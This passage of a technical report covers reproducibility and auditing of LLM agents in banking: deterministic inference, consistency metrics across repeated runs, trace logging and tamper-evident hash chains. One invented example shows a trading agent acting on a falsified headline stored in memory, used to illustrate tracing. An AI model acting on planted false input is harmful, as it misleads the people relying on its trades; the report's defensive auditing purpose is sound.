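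In a separate comparison with the first model, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. So fixing the batch size would not be enough if a cloud provider can move the bank's requests to different machines.

Yuan and colleagues propose calculating at higher precision. With FP32, only 2.2% of the outputs on MATH500 differed between setups, but the model needed twice as much memory and time as with BF16. They therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16-bit form and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs differed. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, so they reverse fewer near ties. Neither method provides bitwise determinism, because the order of addition can still change.

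### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines instead keeps the order of additions the same for every batch, so the result for a request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. This property is called batch invariance. To achieve it, engineers have to change the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each mathematical operation. Three operations in a typical model involve long sums.

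Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the sum of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.

In matrix multiplication, the software cuts the result into tiles, and each core computes one tile at a time. For small batches, standard software may split the sums or switch to a different GPU instruction, which may add in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines measured it as about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, with a larger slowdown for very small batches.

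Attention is harder because it relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so its sums grow with the text. To keep the GPU busy, standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but it may use a different number of parts when the batch changes. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts, so the 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

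Servers also save their calculations for earlier tokens, which can change the grouping too. Suppose the software works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 saved tokens and 48 new ones. Handling them separately takes five blocks, two of them partly empty, while processing all 128 at once takes four. The batch-invariant version puts the saved and new tokens together before it starts adding.

Long inputs cause a similar problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that reads input in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and receives two requests of 6,000 tokens each. Normally the first chunk holds all of the first request and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where the second request is cut depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second request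 and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

### What batch invariance costs

Early batch-invariant software ran slower than standard software. Thinking Machines had an 8-billion-parameter model write 1,000 short answers on one GPU, which took 26 seconds with the standard version and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in its own tests, but still recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

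The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's total output per second fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source server, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings in tests on four GPUs. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could process them. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. When they lowered the load in two of the worst cases until the queues stopped growing, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as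 long as Detent.

Detent is faster because it keeps most of the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that outputs vary because the server chooses among them based on the batch. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. Without retuning, a change in traffic can make the server up to four times slower, but the output stays the same.

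Other researchers have found different ways to reduce the cost:

- CoRun leaves most kernels alone and pads each batch to a fixed size, so that the order of addition has no reason to change.
- LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels, recalculates it in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any token that differs.
- *MarginGate* (2026) describes a version of LLM-42's method that recalculates only when the two leading tokens have close scores. Its developers chose the threshold from tests on maths problems, so a flip across a wider gap could in principle get through.

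Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to their own setup and found it 15–20% slower than Detent, even when only 2% of requests had to be deterministic. LLM-42 should suit that kind of workload, which a bank would have if it needed determinism for only a few requests.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

A company that runs its own models can switch on batch invariance with one setting in either program. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. It works on many recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

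SGLang now lists production use among the reasons for its deterministic mode, along with testing and debugging. The mode also works at temperatures above 0, as long as the seed stays the same. If the developer doesn't choose one, SGLang uses 42.

Xin and colleagues found an exception when sampling with a seed. SGLang's output changed in all 20 of their tests when another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as temperature 0, but stayed the same when every request used the same method. A bank that shares one server among several agents would therefore have to use the same sampling method for all of them.

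A company also needs to test the mode on its own machines. Both programs' modes passed all of Xin and colleagues' tests of batch invariance at temperature 0, which used two models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. But the first version of vLLM's mode failed on every small model that Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested in *Batch-invariance*, though they did not test the model that vLLM's developers used. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. The test involved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them.

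SGLang includes a test that sends the same prompts in different batches and counts the distinct outputs. In LMSYS's results from 50 trials, the standard settings gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode always gave one.

Even a mode that passes these tests guarantees the same output only on the same setup. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. It presents ReproFuse, a system designed to remove this difference by using only arithmetic that follows a common standard. Until such systems are in general use, a bank that wants to repeat an output years later has to keep the model, the same software version, and the same type and number of GPUs.

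### What hosted services promise

Customers who use GPT-6 or Claude through a hosted service can't change the kernels, so they depend on what the provider offers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its older interface, now labels the seed setting "deprecated".

OpenAI still lets developers set the temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they switch off reasoning. They can't switch it off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also doesn't return token probabilities when reasoning is on, so a bank can't use them to check whether a recommendation was a close call.

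A setting can also have no effect without anyone noticing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers, accepts requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that include a temperature but ignores the setting, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. It gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7. A bank's records might then list temperature 0 for thousands of decisions even though the model never used it.

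A customer can usually control the version of the model. Pinning means requesting a fixed version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of a name such as "chat-latest", whose underlying model OpenAI changed again on 7 October 2026. Pinning protects the bank from such changes, but not from the effects of batches or changes to the provider's servers.

It also works only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before their shutdown on 14 January 2027.

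These periods are short compared with some legal retention periods. If a US lender used that version of GPT-5 to refuse a loan in November 2026, Regulation B would require it to keep the application records until about December 2028, two years after the model shuts down. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a retired model, but customers must negotiate this with its sales team.

Hosts retire open-weight models too. The cloud data company Snowflake scheduled two of OpenAI's open-weight models, along with Claude Opus 4, for withdrawal on 1 May 2026. Requests naming these models will fail after that date, according to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Unlike Claude Opus 4, the open-weight models can still be downloaded and run elsewhere.

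### Choosing between self-hosting, pinning and caching

Besides self-hosting and pinning, a company can cache the model's answers. The software stores each answer with the full request that produced it. If an identical request arrives later, it returns the stored answer without running the model. This differs from the "prompt caching" that providers offer, which saves calculations on the input but still generates a new answer.

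| Approach | What it secures | What it costs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting with batch-invariant kernels | Bitwise determinism of the model's output on a fixed setup | GPUs, specialist staff and slower output; only models that the company can run itself | New hardware or software version, unsupported features, mixed sampling settings |
| Pinned hosted model | The same model version until its retirement | Little at first, then tests of a replacement each time a model retires | Changes in batches or servers, early retirement |
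| Caching past answers | The same answer to an identical request, on any model | Storage, and protection of the personal data in it | Any small change to the request, or an answer that is out of date |

Caching is the cheapest way to get identical output, but it works only for requests the model has already answered. If the system prompt includes today's date, tomorrow's request won't match the cached one. For an agent, the software has to cache every model call in the run, and a single changed tool result makes the next call a new request.

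Matching requests too loosely is worse. Suppose the bank looks up stored recommendations by alert number alone. The agent recommends "dismiss", and the next day the beneficiary appears on the sanctions list. If an analyst resubmits the alert, the cache returns "dismiss" again. If the bank had matched the complete request, including the sanctions check result, the software would have found no match and run the model.

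A cached answer also can't help the bank test an explanation. To check whether missed payments led to a refusal, the bank deletes them from the loan application and submits it again. This is a new request, so the model has to run. Self-hosting is most useful for this kind of test, but only if the bank also uses the self-hosted model for its real decisions, because tests on one model wouldn't explain why a different model refused an applicant.

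The payment-alert agent has less need for exact repetition. A pinned hosted model may be enough if the bank keeps complete traces and measures how often whole runs of the agent reach different recommendations.

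## Measuring how much an agent varies between runs

A tester can measure how much an agent varies by running it several times on each of a set of cases and comparing the traces. Suppose the bank does this with the payment-alert agent, using 100 old alerts. The result depends on which conditions the bank keeps fixed, what it counts as the same behaviour and how many times it runs the agent on each alert.

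### Fixing the conditions

The bank should use the same model version, prompts, tool definitions and code for extracting the decision from the model's text in every run. The tools should return saved data. If a tool can change data, the bank has to restore the original data before each run. Otherwise the agent might release the payment in the first run and find nothing left to decide in the second.

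The bank also has to switch off any cache of past answers, because reusing them would make the runs agree automatically. If the model is hosted, the bank should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours. Server load affects rounding, so ten runs at 3 a.m. might agree more often than ten runs spread over a working day.

### Choosing what to compare

Khatchadourian describes five levels at which a tester can compare runs. Arguments are the inputs the agent gives a tool, such as a name to check.

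| Level | What has to match | A difference it would reveal in the payment-alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Final label | "Investigate" in one run, "escalate" in another |
| Set of tools | Which tools appear | One run without a sanctions check |
| Order of tools | Tool names in order, including repeats | A second lookup of the customer profile |
| Arguments | Tool names, order and inputs | A sanctions check on the trading name instead of the legal name |
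| Results | All of these and the returned values | The same check finds a match in only one run |

If two runs call the same tools in the same order, they also call the same set of tools. A more detailed comparison of tool calls can therefore never show higher agreement than a less detailed one. Agreement on the decision can be higher or lower than agreement on tool calls, because two runs can call the same tools and reach different decisions, or call different tools and reach the same decision.

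Comparing the whole text of an agent's outputs between runs is usually too strict. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that fewer than 5% of agents' final answers matched word for word, even when the tool calls followed the same order.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) compared the text that five models returned when given the same financial tasks repeatedly. It covered three tasks, with 16 runs per condition and 480 in all. At temperature 0, two small models returned identical text every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had a consistency of only 12.5% (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). At temperature 0.2, database queries stayed identical, but consistency fell to between 25% and 75% for answers based on company filings.

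The major rules don't require identical text, and two differently worded answers can contain the same facts, so Khatchadourian and Franco went too far in concluding that the largest model was unsuitable for regulated work. Five models are also too few to show that size caused the difference.

### Choosing the number of runs and cases

Unanimity is the share of cases on which every repeated run agreed. For Q cases with k runs each,

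U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_Q) / Q,

where u is 1 for a case if all k runs gave the same result and 0 otherwise. A unanimity of 84% means that all the runs agreed on 84% of the cases. It doesn't mean that 84% of the runs agreed.

Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of runs rises, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Khatchadourian calculates the chance that all k runs agree as 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. For 20 runs it would be 12%. A supplier that reports unanimity over three runs will therefore look better than one that reports it over eight, even if their agents are equally consistent.

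*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also reporting the share of pairs of runs that differ. For the same agent, that share averages 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), however many runs there are.

A small number of runs can easily miss rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing the less common label at least once, the bank would need 29 runs of that alert. A perfect record doesn't prove that the agent always succeeds either, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, which makes the result look certain.

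More runs also can't replace more cases. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

(b + w/k) / Q,

where b measures how much success rates differ between cases, and w how much outcomes vary between runs of the same case. Extra runs reduce only the part that comes from w.

In their simulation of 20 cases with 20 runs each, the standard error was about 7 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate cases gave 2.5 points, which was far too low. By the same formula, 400 runs split across 100 cases would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The bank could start with a few runs of each of its 100 alerts, then add more for alerts where the result changed or a mistake would be serious.

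### Khatchadourian's study of financial agents

The 2,957 runs in Khatchadourian's study show how much the level of comparison matters. They covered 50 payment alerts and 50 faulty data records, all invented. For each data record, the agent could look up reference data and past fixes before fixing, quarantining or escalating the record. Local models ran eight times per case and hosted models three times. The table shows how often all runs of a case agreed, for the models that used tools.

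| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: decision | Alerts: tool order | Data records: decision | Data records: tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% (44 cases) | 41% (44 cases) | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% (25 cases) | 20% (25 cases) |

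Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the data records but its tool order on only 26%. The set of tools it used changed on 44% of the records. On the payment alerts, it always used the same set, so only the order or number of calls varied.

On three alerts, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but did not always reach the same decision. A tester who looked only at tool names would have missed the difference.

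The table doesn't rank the models fairly, because the hosted models had fewer runs in which to differ and the settings weren't the same. Khatchadourian's software requested temperature 0 for the local models and Gemini but left the temperature out of its requests to Claude, even though the logs recorded it as 0.

Other logging faults made part of the record unusable. The software did not mark its default decisions, which may account for some of the agreement. It also rewrote the logs of cases where decisions had changed, and replaced the tools' results with empty lists. As a result, Khatchadourian could not check whether the tools' results supported what the agents wrote in the cases that most needed inspection.

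### Tests on newer models

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same 100 cases, this time recording arguments and results. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measures agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common result. If two of three runs agree, the case scores 67%, whereas a measure that required all three to agree would score it zero.

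| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures exclude ten of the 200 combinations of model and case because their records were incomplete. Even when all three decisions agreed, the tool calls differed about two-thirds of the time.

One case shows why the arguments in tool calls can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. In the first run, its search of past fixes found nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different search phrase and found an entry about 50 earlier cases, which supported escalation. The runs would have looked identical in a log with only the tool names. The decision was the same each time, so the case doesn't show that the different search caused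 harm.

It isn't clear whether more capable models are more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. By contrast, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that agents were much more consistent at finding the cause of system failures when they used a stronger model. The share of cases they solved in only one or two of three runs fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, the stronger model.

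How a model reaches its decisions also affects how much they vary between runs. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes a test in which researchers restarted the same model on the same hardware several times. The model changed 3% of its decisions between restarts when it used its normal process, but only 0.29% when reasoning was off and it answered with a single token. The researchers detected no difference in accuracy. However, the cases resembled the model's training data, so the result may not hold for an unfamiliar policy.

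*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines an agent in real company use that answered 739 questions ten times each. Most differences between runs started when the agent planned what to look up, although the exact proportions depend on how similar two steps had to be to count as the same. A company could try restricting the agent's choices at that stage, but would then need to check that its answers hadn't become worse.

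### Measuring repeated success

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the agent did its task correctly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistent success called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It may suit a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep the best, but a bank whose agent sends real payments should look at pass^k because it needs the agent to succeed every time.

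If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the agent handles an alert correctly in eight runs out of ten. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 47%. Simply cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

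The bank also has to calculate pass^k for each alert before averaging. If the agent always succeeds on half the alerts and always fails on the rest, its average success rate and pass^8 are both 50%. If it has a 50% chance of success on every alert, the average is still 50% but pass^8 is 0.4%.

Yao and colleagues tested agents that handled requests from simulated customers, and judged success mainly by whether the database ended up in the right state. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was only about 25%.

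Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 synthetic business tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds.

| Model | Average success | All 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 was nine points behind Claude Opus 5 in average success but 30 points behind in repeated success. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would be misleading. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customers, since a language model wrote their replies.

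A case can score high on repeated agreement and low on repeated success, or the reverse. If the payment-alert agent wrongly dismisses an alert in all eight runs, the case scores 1 for unanimity of decisions and 0 for pass^8. If it correctly escalates the alert every time but calls the tools in two different orders, the case scores 1 for pass^8 and 0 for unanimity of tool order.

### How small differences add up

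If an agent takes its usual step 98% of the time and the steps are independent, it will follow its usual path through a 20-step task in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). To follow that path in 90% of runs, it would have to take its usual step about 99.5% of the time.

The steps in a real run aren't independent, because an early mistake can affect many later steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and its effects carried forward until the run failed.

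Other differences have no lasting effect. The payment-alert agent ends up with the same information whether it looks up the customer profile before or after the sanctions list. This helps explain why the decisions in DFAH-Bench agreed much more often than the tool calls. The 67% is a rough estimate of how often the agent follows the same path, and its decisions may agree more often than that.

The bank also shouldn't assume that results from short cases apply to long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that, across 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex.

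### When stable behaviour is wrong

An agent can score well on agreement by giving nearly every case the same answer. In Khatchadourian's first set of data records, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" for 49 of the 50 records, although the intended answers were much more varied. "Quarantine" was also the default the software filled in. The 84% unanimity therefore doesn't show that the model weighed each record and reached the same conclusion each time.

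An agent can also break a simple rule every time. In a later test for *DFAH-Bench*, the rule was to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two accounts. The model Granite 4.1 3B found a difference of 2,000 cents but answered "investigate" rather than escalating in all three runs.

Khatchadourian found the same problem with two models that decided whether a banking agent's proposed actions should go ahead. Each model judged 108 invented situations three times. Jev, a specialised service, was more consistent than DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. On average, 98.7% of Jev's verdicts on a situation agreed, against 93.1% for DeepSeek. But only 54.5% of Jev's verdicts followed the written rules, against 82.6% of DeepSeek's. Jev was wrong all three times on 46 situations, and DeepSeek on nine.

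Incomplete logs can also agree perfectly. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the logs of 48 runs. Agreement stayed at 100% because the logs of the same case had lost the same calls. Only a comparison with a separate record, which was written as each tool finished, revealed all the deletions. The bank should therefore check that its logs are complete before it calculates agreement.

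### Deciding which differences matter

The bank should write rules for what counts as a difference before it sees the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues needed such rules for agents that order tests and medicines in a benchmark based on real patients' anonymised records. They ignored the sequence of search terms, and also ignored timestamps when comparing the medical content of orders. They still compared the addresses to which the agent sent orders, because the records system would reject an order sent to the wrong address.

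An 8-billion-parameter model running at temperature 0.7 placed orders on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between five identical runs on every task. On 28 tasks, the orders differed in a medical code, a dose or what the test was supposed to measure. On 22 tasks, the benchmark marked every run as the same failure. The models in this study were small and often failed, so the rates probably don't apply to larger ones. But a pass-or-fail score could hide such differences for any model.

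Yagubyan's finding on tool arguments is more reassuring. In 1,140 runs of six older models on office tasks, variation in arguments had no significant link with success. The effect probably depends on which argument varies. Writing "alice" instead of "Alice" may change nothing in a contact search, but a different dose or account number could be serious. Agents with a stable tool order were right 90% of the time and those with a less stable order 61%. The scoring partly explains this gap, because a run that skipped a required tool automatically counted as wrong.

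For the payment-alert agent, the bank might use these rules:

| Difference between runs | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| Customer profile looked up before or after the sanctions check | Harmless if both lookups return the same results |
| No sanctions check in one run | A failure if the bank's policy requires the check, even if the recommendation is the same |
| Different name in the sanctions check | Compare the results, and find out which name the policy requires |
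| Different wording of the reason | Harmless if the facts and figures match |
| Different recommendation | Ask an experienced analyst which one is right, and whether the alert was a close call |

Khatchadourian suggests sorting the differences into documented harmless variation, possible control failures and unresolved cases. Someone who knows the task has to make that judgement, and nobody has yet tested how well the method works or how long it takes.

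Averages can hide individual cases, so the bank should inspect both. In Khatchadourian's first study, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 99.6% agreement on both its decisions and the order of its tool calls. But on one data record, it decided to fix the problem in all eight runs and called the tool that applies the fix in only seven.

The bank can then set a separate limit for each kind of difference. It might tolerate a few alerts that move between "investigate" and "escalate", since an analyst will look at them either way, but no runs that skip the sanctions check.

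## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

To establish what the payment-alert agent did with one customer's payment last March, the bank needs a trace detailed enough for an outsider to follow the run without calling the model again. Repeated runs can't establish this, because they only show how often the agent changes its recommendation.

### What a trace has to contain

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, propose testing whether a reviewer can use the records alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the information the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. Their survey covers agents that trade securities, but the test works for other enterprise agents too.

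To pass it, the bank needs to record:

- the exact text that went to the model at each step, and the exact response
- the versions of the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the bank's own code
- the settings that the software actually sent to the provider
- the inputs and result of each tool call, with the time and the version of the data behind it
- errors and retries
- the identity under which the agent acted, and its permissions at that moment
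- who approved, changed or refused the agent's proposal, and what information they had.

The bank should copy the settings from the outgoing request, because a configuration file may contain a temperature that never reached the model.

Each retry needs its own entry. Suppose the agent sends the payment system a request to release the £48,000, gets no reply and tries again. If the second attempt overwrites the first, the log won't show an auditor that the bank may have paid twice. Khatchadourian also recommends keeping missing data distinct from an empty result. An empty field after a sanctions check could mean that the check found no match, or that the software failed to save the result.

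### A sample record

The bank might record the invented £48,000 alert like this:

| Event | Time | What the bank stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run starts | 10:02:11 | Run 5531 on alert 20417, started by the alert queue's service account; agent version 4.2, system prompt 17, tool definitions 9 |
| 2. Model call | 10:02:12 | Full request and response; model requested and model that responded (both "example-model-2026-09-01"); reasoning "medium", no temperature sent |
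| 3. Sanctions check | 10:02:15 | Name searched: "Norvale Trading"; list dated 3 December; result: no match |
| 4. Customer profile | 10:02:16 | Customer 88213; read-only access; full result |
| 5. Risk score, first attempt | 10:02:17 | Inputs; error: no reply after five seconds |
| 6. Risk score, second attempt | 10:02:22 | Retry of event 5 with the same inputs; result: 54, medium |
| 7. Model call | 10:02:24 | Full request and response, with the label "investigate" and a reason; same model and settings |
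| 8. Label read | 10:02:31 | Code found "investigate" in event 7 and did not use the default |
| 9. Human review | 10:19:40 | Analyst 117 opened events 3, 4 and 7 and accepted the recommendation |

An auditor can follow the whole run from this record and may find a mistake in it. For example, "Norvale Trading" is a trading name, so the auditor can check whether the sanctions list contains the company under its legal name.

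The reason in event 7 is still only the model's own account, which Ren and colleagues treat as a claim to test.

### Rebuilding the state from an event log

The sample is an event log, so software adds each new event at the end and never changes earlier ones. The bank can reconstruct what the agent knew at a given moment by applying the events in order up to that moment. At 10:02:20, for example, the agent had the sanctions result and the customer profile but no risk score. A database that holds only the latest status of each alert would contain "investigate" but no record of how the agent reached that result.

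Event logs are especially useful for agents whose memory lasts from one run to the next. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a falsified headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on day 1, stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, and buys shares on days 3 and 5. A log of orders alone would not connect those purchases to the headline. If the log also records when the agent stored the belief and each time the agent read it, a reviewer can trace both purchases back to the headline and establish that a bond trade on day 4 was unrelated to it.

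### Workflow engines that reuse completed steps

A durable workflow engine runs a process in steps and stores the result of each completed step. If the server crashes, the engine restarts the workflow's code from the beginning. When the code reaches a step with a stored result, the engine returns that result instead of running the step again.

If the bank's server crashes after event 4, the engine returns the stored model response, sanctions result and profile, and the agent continues with the risk score. Without stored results, the agent would start over and might call different tools, so the log could contain parts of two runs.

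The code that connects the steps has to be deterministic, or it might run different steps when it is rerun. The steps themselves can produce different results each time, so developers can put model and tool calls in them. Dapr, an open-source system for building distributed applications, includes an engine of this kind. Duiker and Ibryam's *What's New in Dapr 1.18* gives the example of Uniphar, which uses it for more than 400 workflows that resume from exact checkpoints after a failure.

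The engine can still repeat a step, such as sending a payment, if a crash comes after the action but before the engine has stored the result. To prevent a double payment, the bank can give each payment a unique reference so that the payment system can reject a repeat.

An engine's history is more useful to an auditor if the developers made each model call and tool call a separate step, because it then contains most of a trace. If they made the agent's entire loop one step, the history contains only the alert and the recommendation.

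### Replaying a run against stored tool responses

The bank may also want to rerun old alerts, for instance to find out how the agent would have handled them with a new prompt. In a replay with stored responses, software intercepts each tool call and looks for a call in the original run with the same tool and inputs. If it finds one, it returns the stored result. If the agent made the same call several times, the software returns the results in their original order.

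The bank has to decide which differences between calls to ignore. Khatchadourian gives the order of fields in a request as one that may not matter, and a changed account identifier as one that usually does. For calls that have no stored answer, the bank can choose among these rules:

| Rule for an unmatched call | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and mark the run as diverged | No new evidence enters the replay | There may be no decision to compare |
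| Return an error | The run can continue | The error may change the decision |
| Query the live tool and mark the result | The agent gets a real answer | The data may have changed, and only read-only tools are safe |
| Query a copy of the data from the original date | Closest to the original conditions | The bank has to keep dated copies |

The bank can also feed the model's stored responses back into its own code, so that only that code runs. If the code is deterministic, it gives the same result every time. An engineer could then check how the code read the label in event 7, even after the provider has retired the model.

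### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for the records software produces about its own activity. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start, end and attributes. Linked spans form a trace. The project's conventions for generative AI define spans for running an agent, calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents.

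OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns each attribute a level. For a span that covers an agent's run, the main ones are:

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required in certain conditions, such as when available | Agent's name, ID and version; requested model; seed; conversation ID; type of error |
| Recommended | Temperature, model that responded, response ID, token counts |
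| Opt-in | System prompt, messages sent to the model |

Recording tool calls and their results is also opt-in, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. A bank that keeps the default settings will therefore know which model ran and how many tokens it used, but won't have the text the agent read or wrote. Recording retrieved documents is opt-in too. Even with that option on, the record may contain only each document's ID and relevance score (OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*), so the bank has to keep the version of each document that the agent used.

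The provider attribute can be wrong because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. OpenTelemetry suggests that the model names and server address may help identify the system that responded.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) reported in May that their status was "Development" and listed changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the attribute "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep the old format by default, so two agents at the same bank may use different names for the same thing. The conventions have since moved to their own repository (OpenTelemetry's *Moved*), where TrueFoundry reports that they remain in development. The bank should store the conventions' version with each trace so that an auditor can still interpret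 the fields years later.

A trace that follows the conventions can still fall short as an audit trail. Engineers who trace software to find slow operations often keep only a sample of the traces, but an auditor may ask about any run. Ren and colleagues also point out that the conventions have no attributes for some facts that matter in finance, such as the date a piece of data refers to or the intent behind an order. The bank would have to add its own attributes for these.

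### Making later changes detectable

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone at the bank can edit it without leaving a sign. Hash chains make edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a function computes from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different hash. The bank could protect the sample record in four steps:

1. Software computes the hash of event 1 with a standard function such as SHA-256.
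2. For each later event, it computes the hash of the event's content together with the previous event's hash: hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, eventₙ).
3. At regular intervals, it signs the latest hash with a private key. The signed hash is called a checkpoint.
4. It sends the checkpoint to someone outside the team that runs the log, such as a public timestamping service.

If someone later changes "investigate" to "dismiss" in event 7, its hash no longer matches the stored one. The person could recompute the hashes of events 7, 8 and 9, but the new hash of event 9 would not match the one signed in a checkpoint made after that event. The same checkpoint shows if event 9 has been deleted, because the first eight events still form a valid chain but their last hash doesn't match the signed one.

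Write-once storage adds another layer of protection, because nobody can overwrite or delete a record in it before a set date.

The chain itself adds little delay or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. If the payment-alert agent handles 2,000 alerts a day with nine events each, the chain takes up about 9 megabytes a day. The full text of the requests and responses would take up much more.

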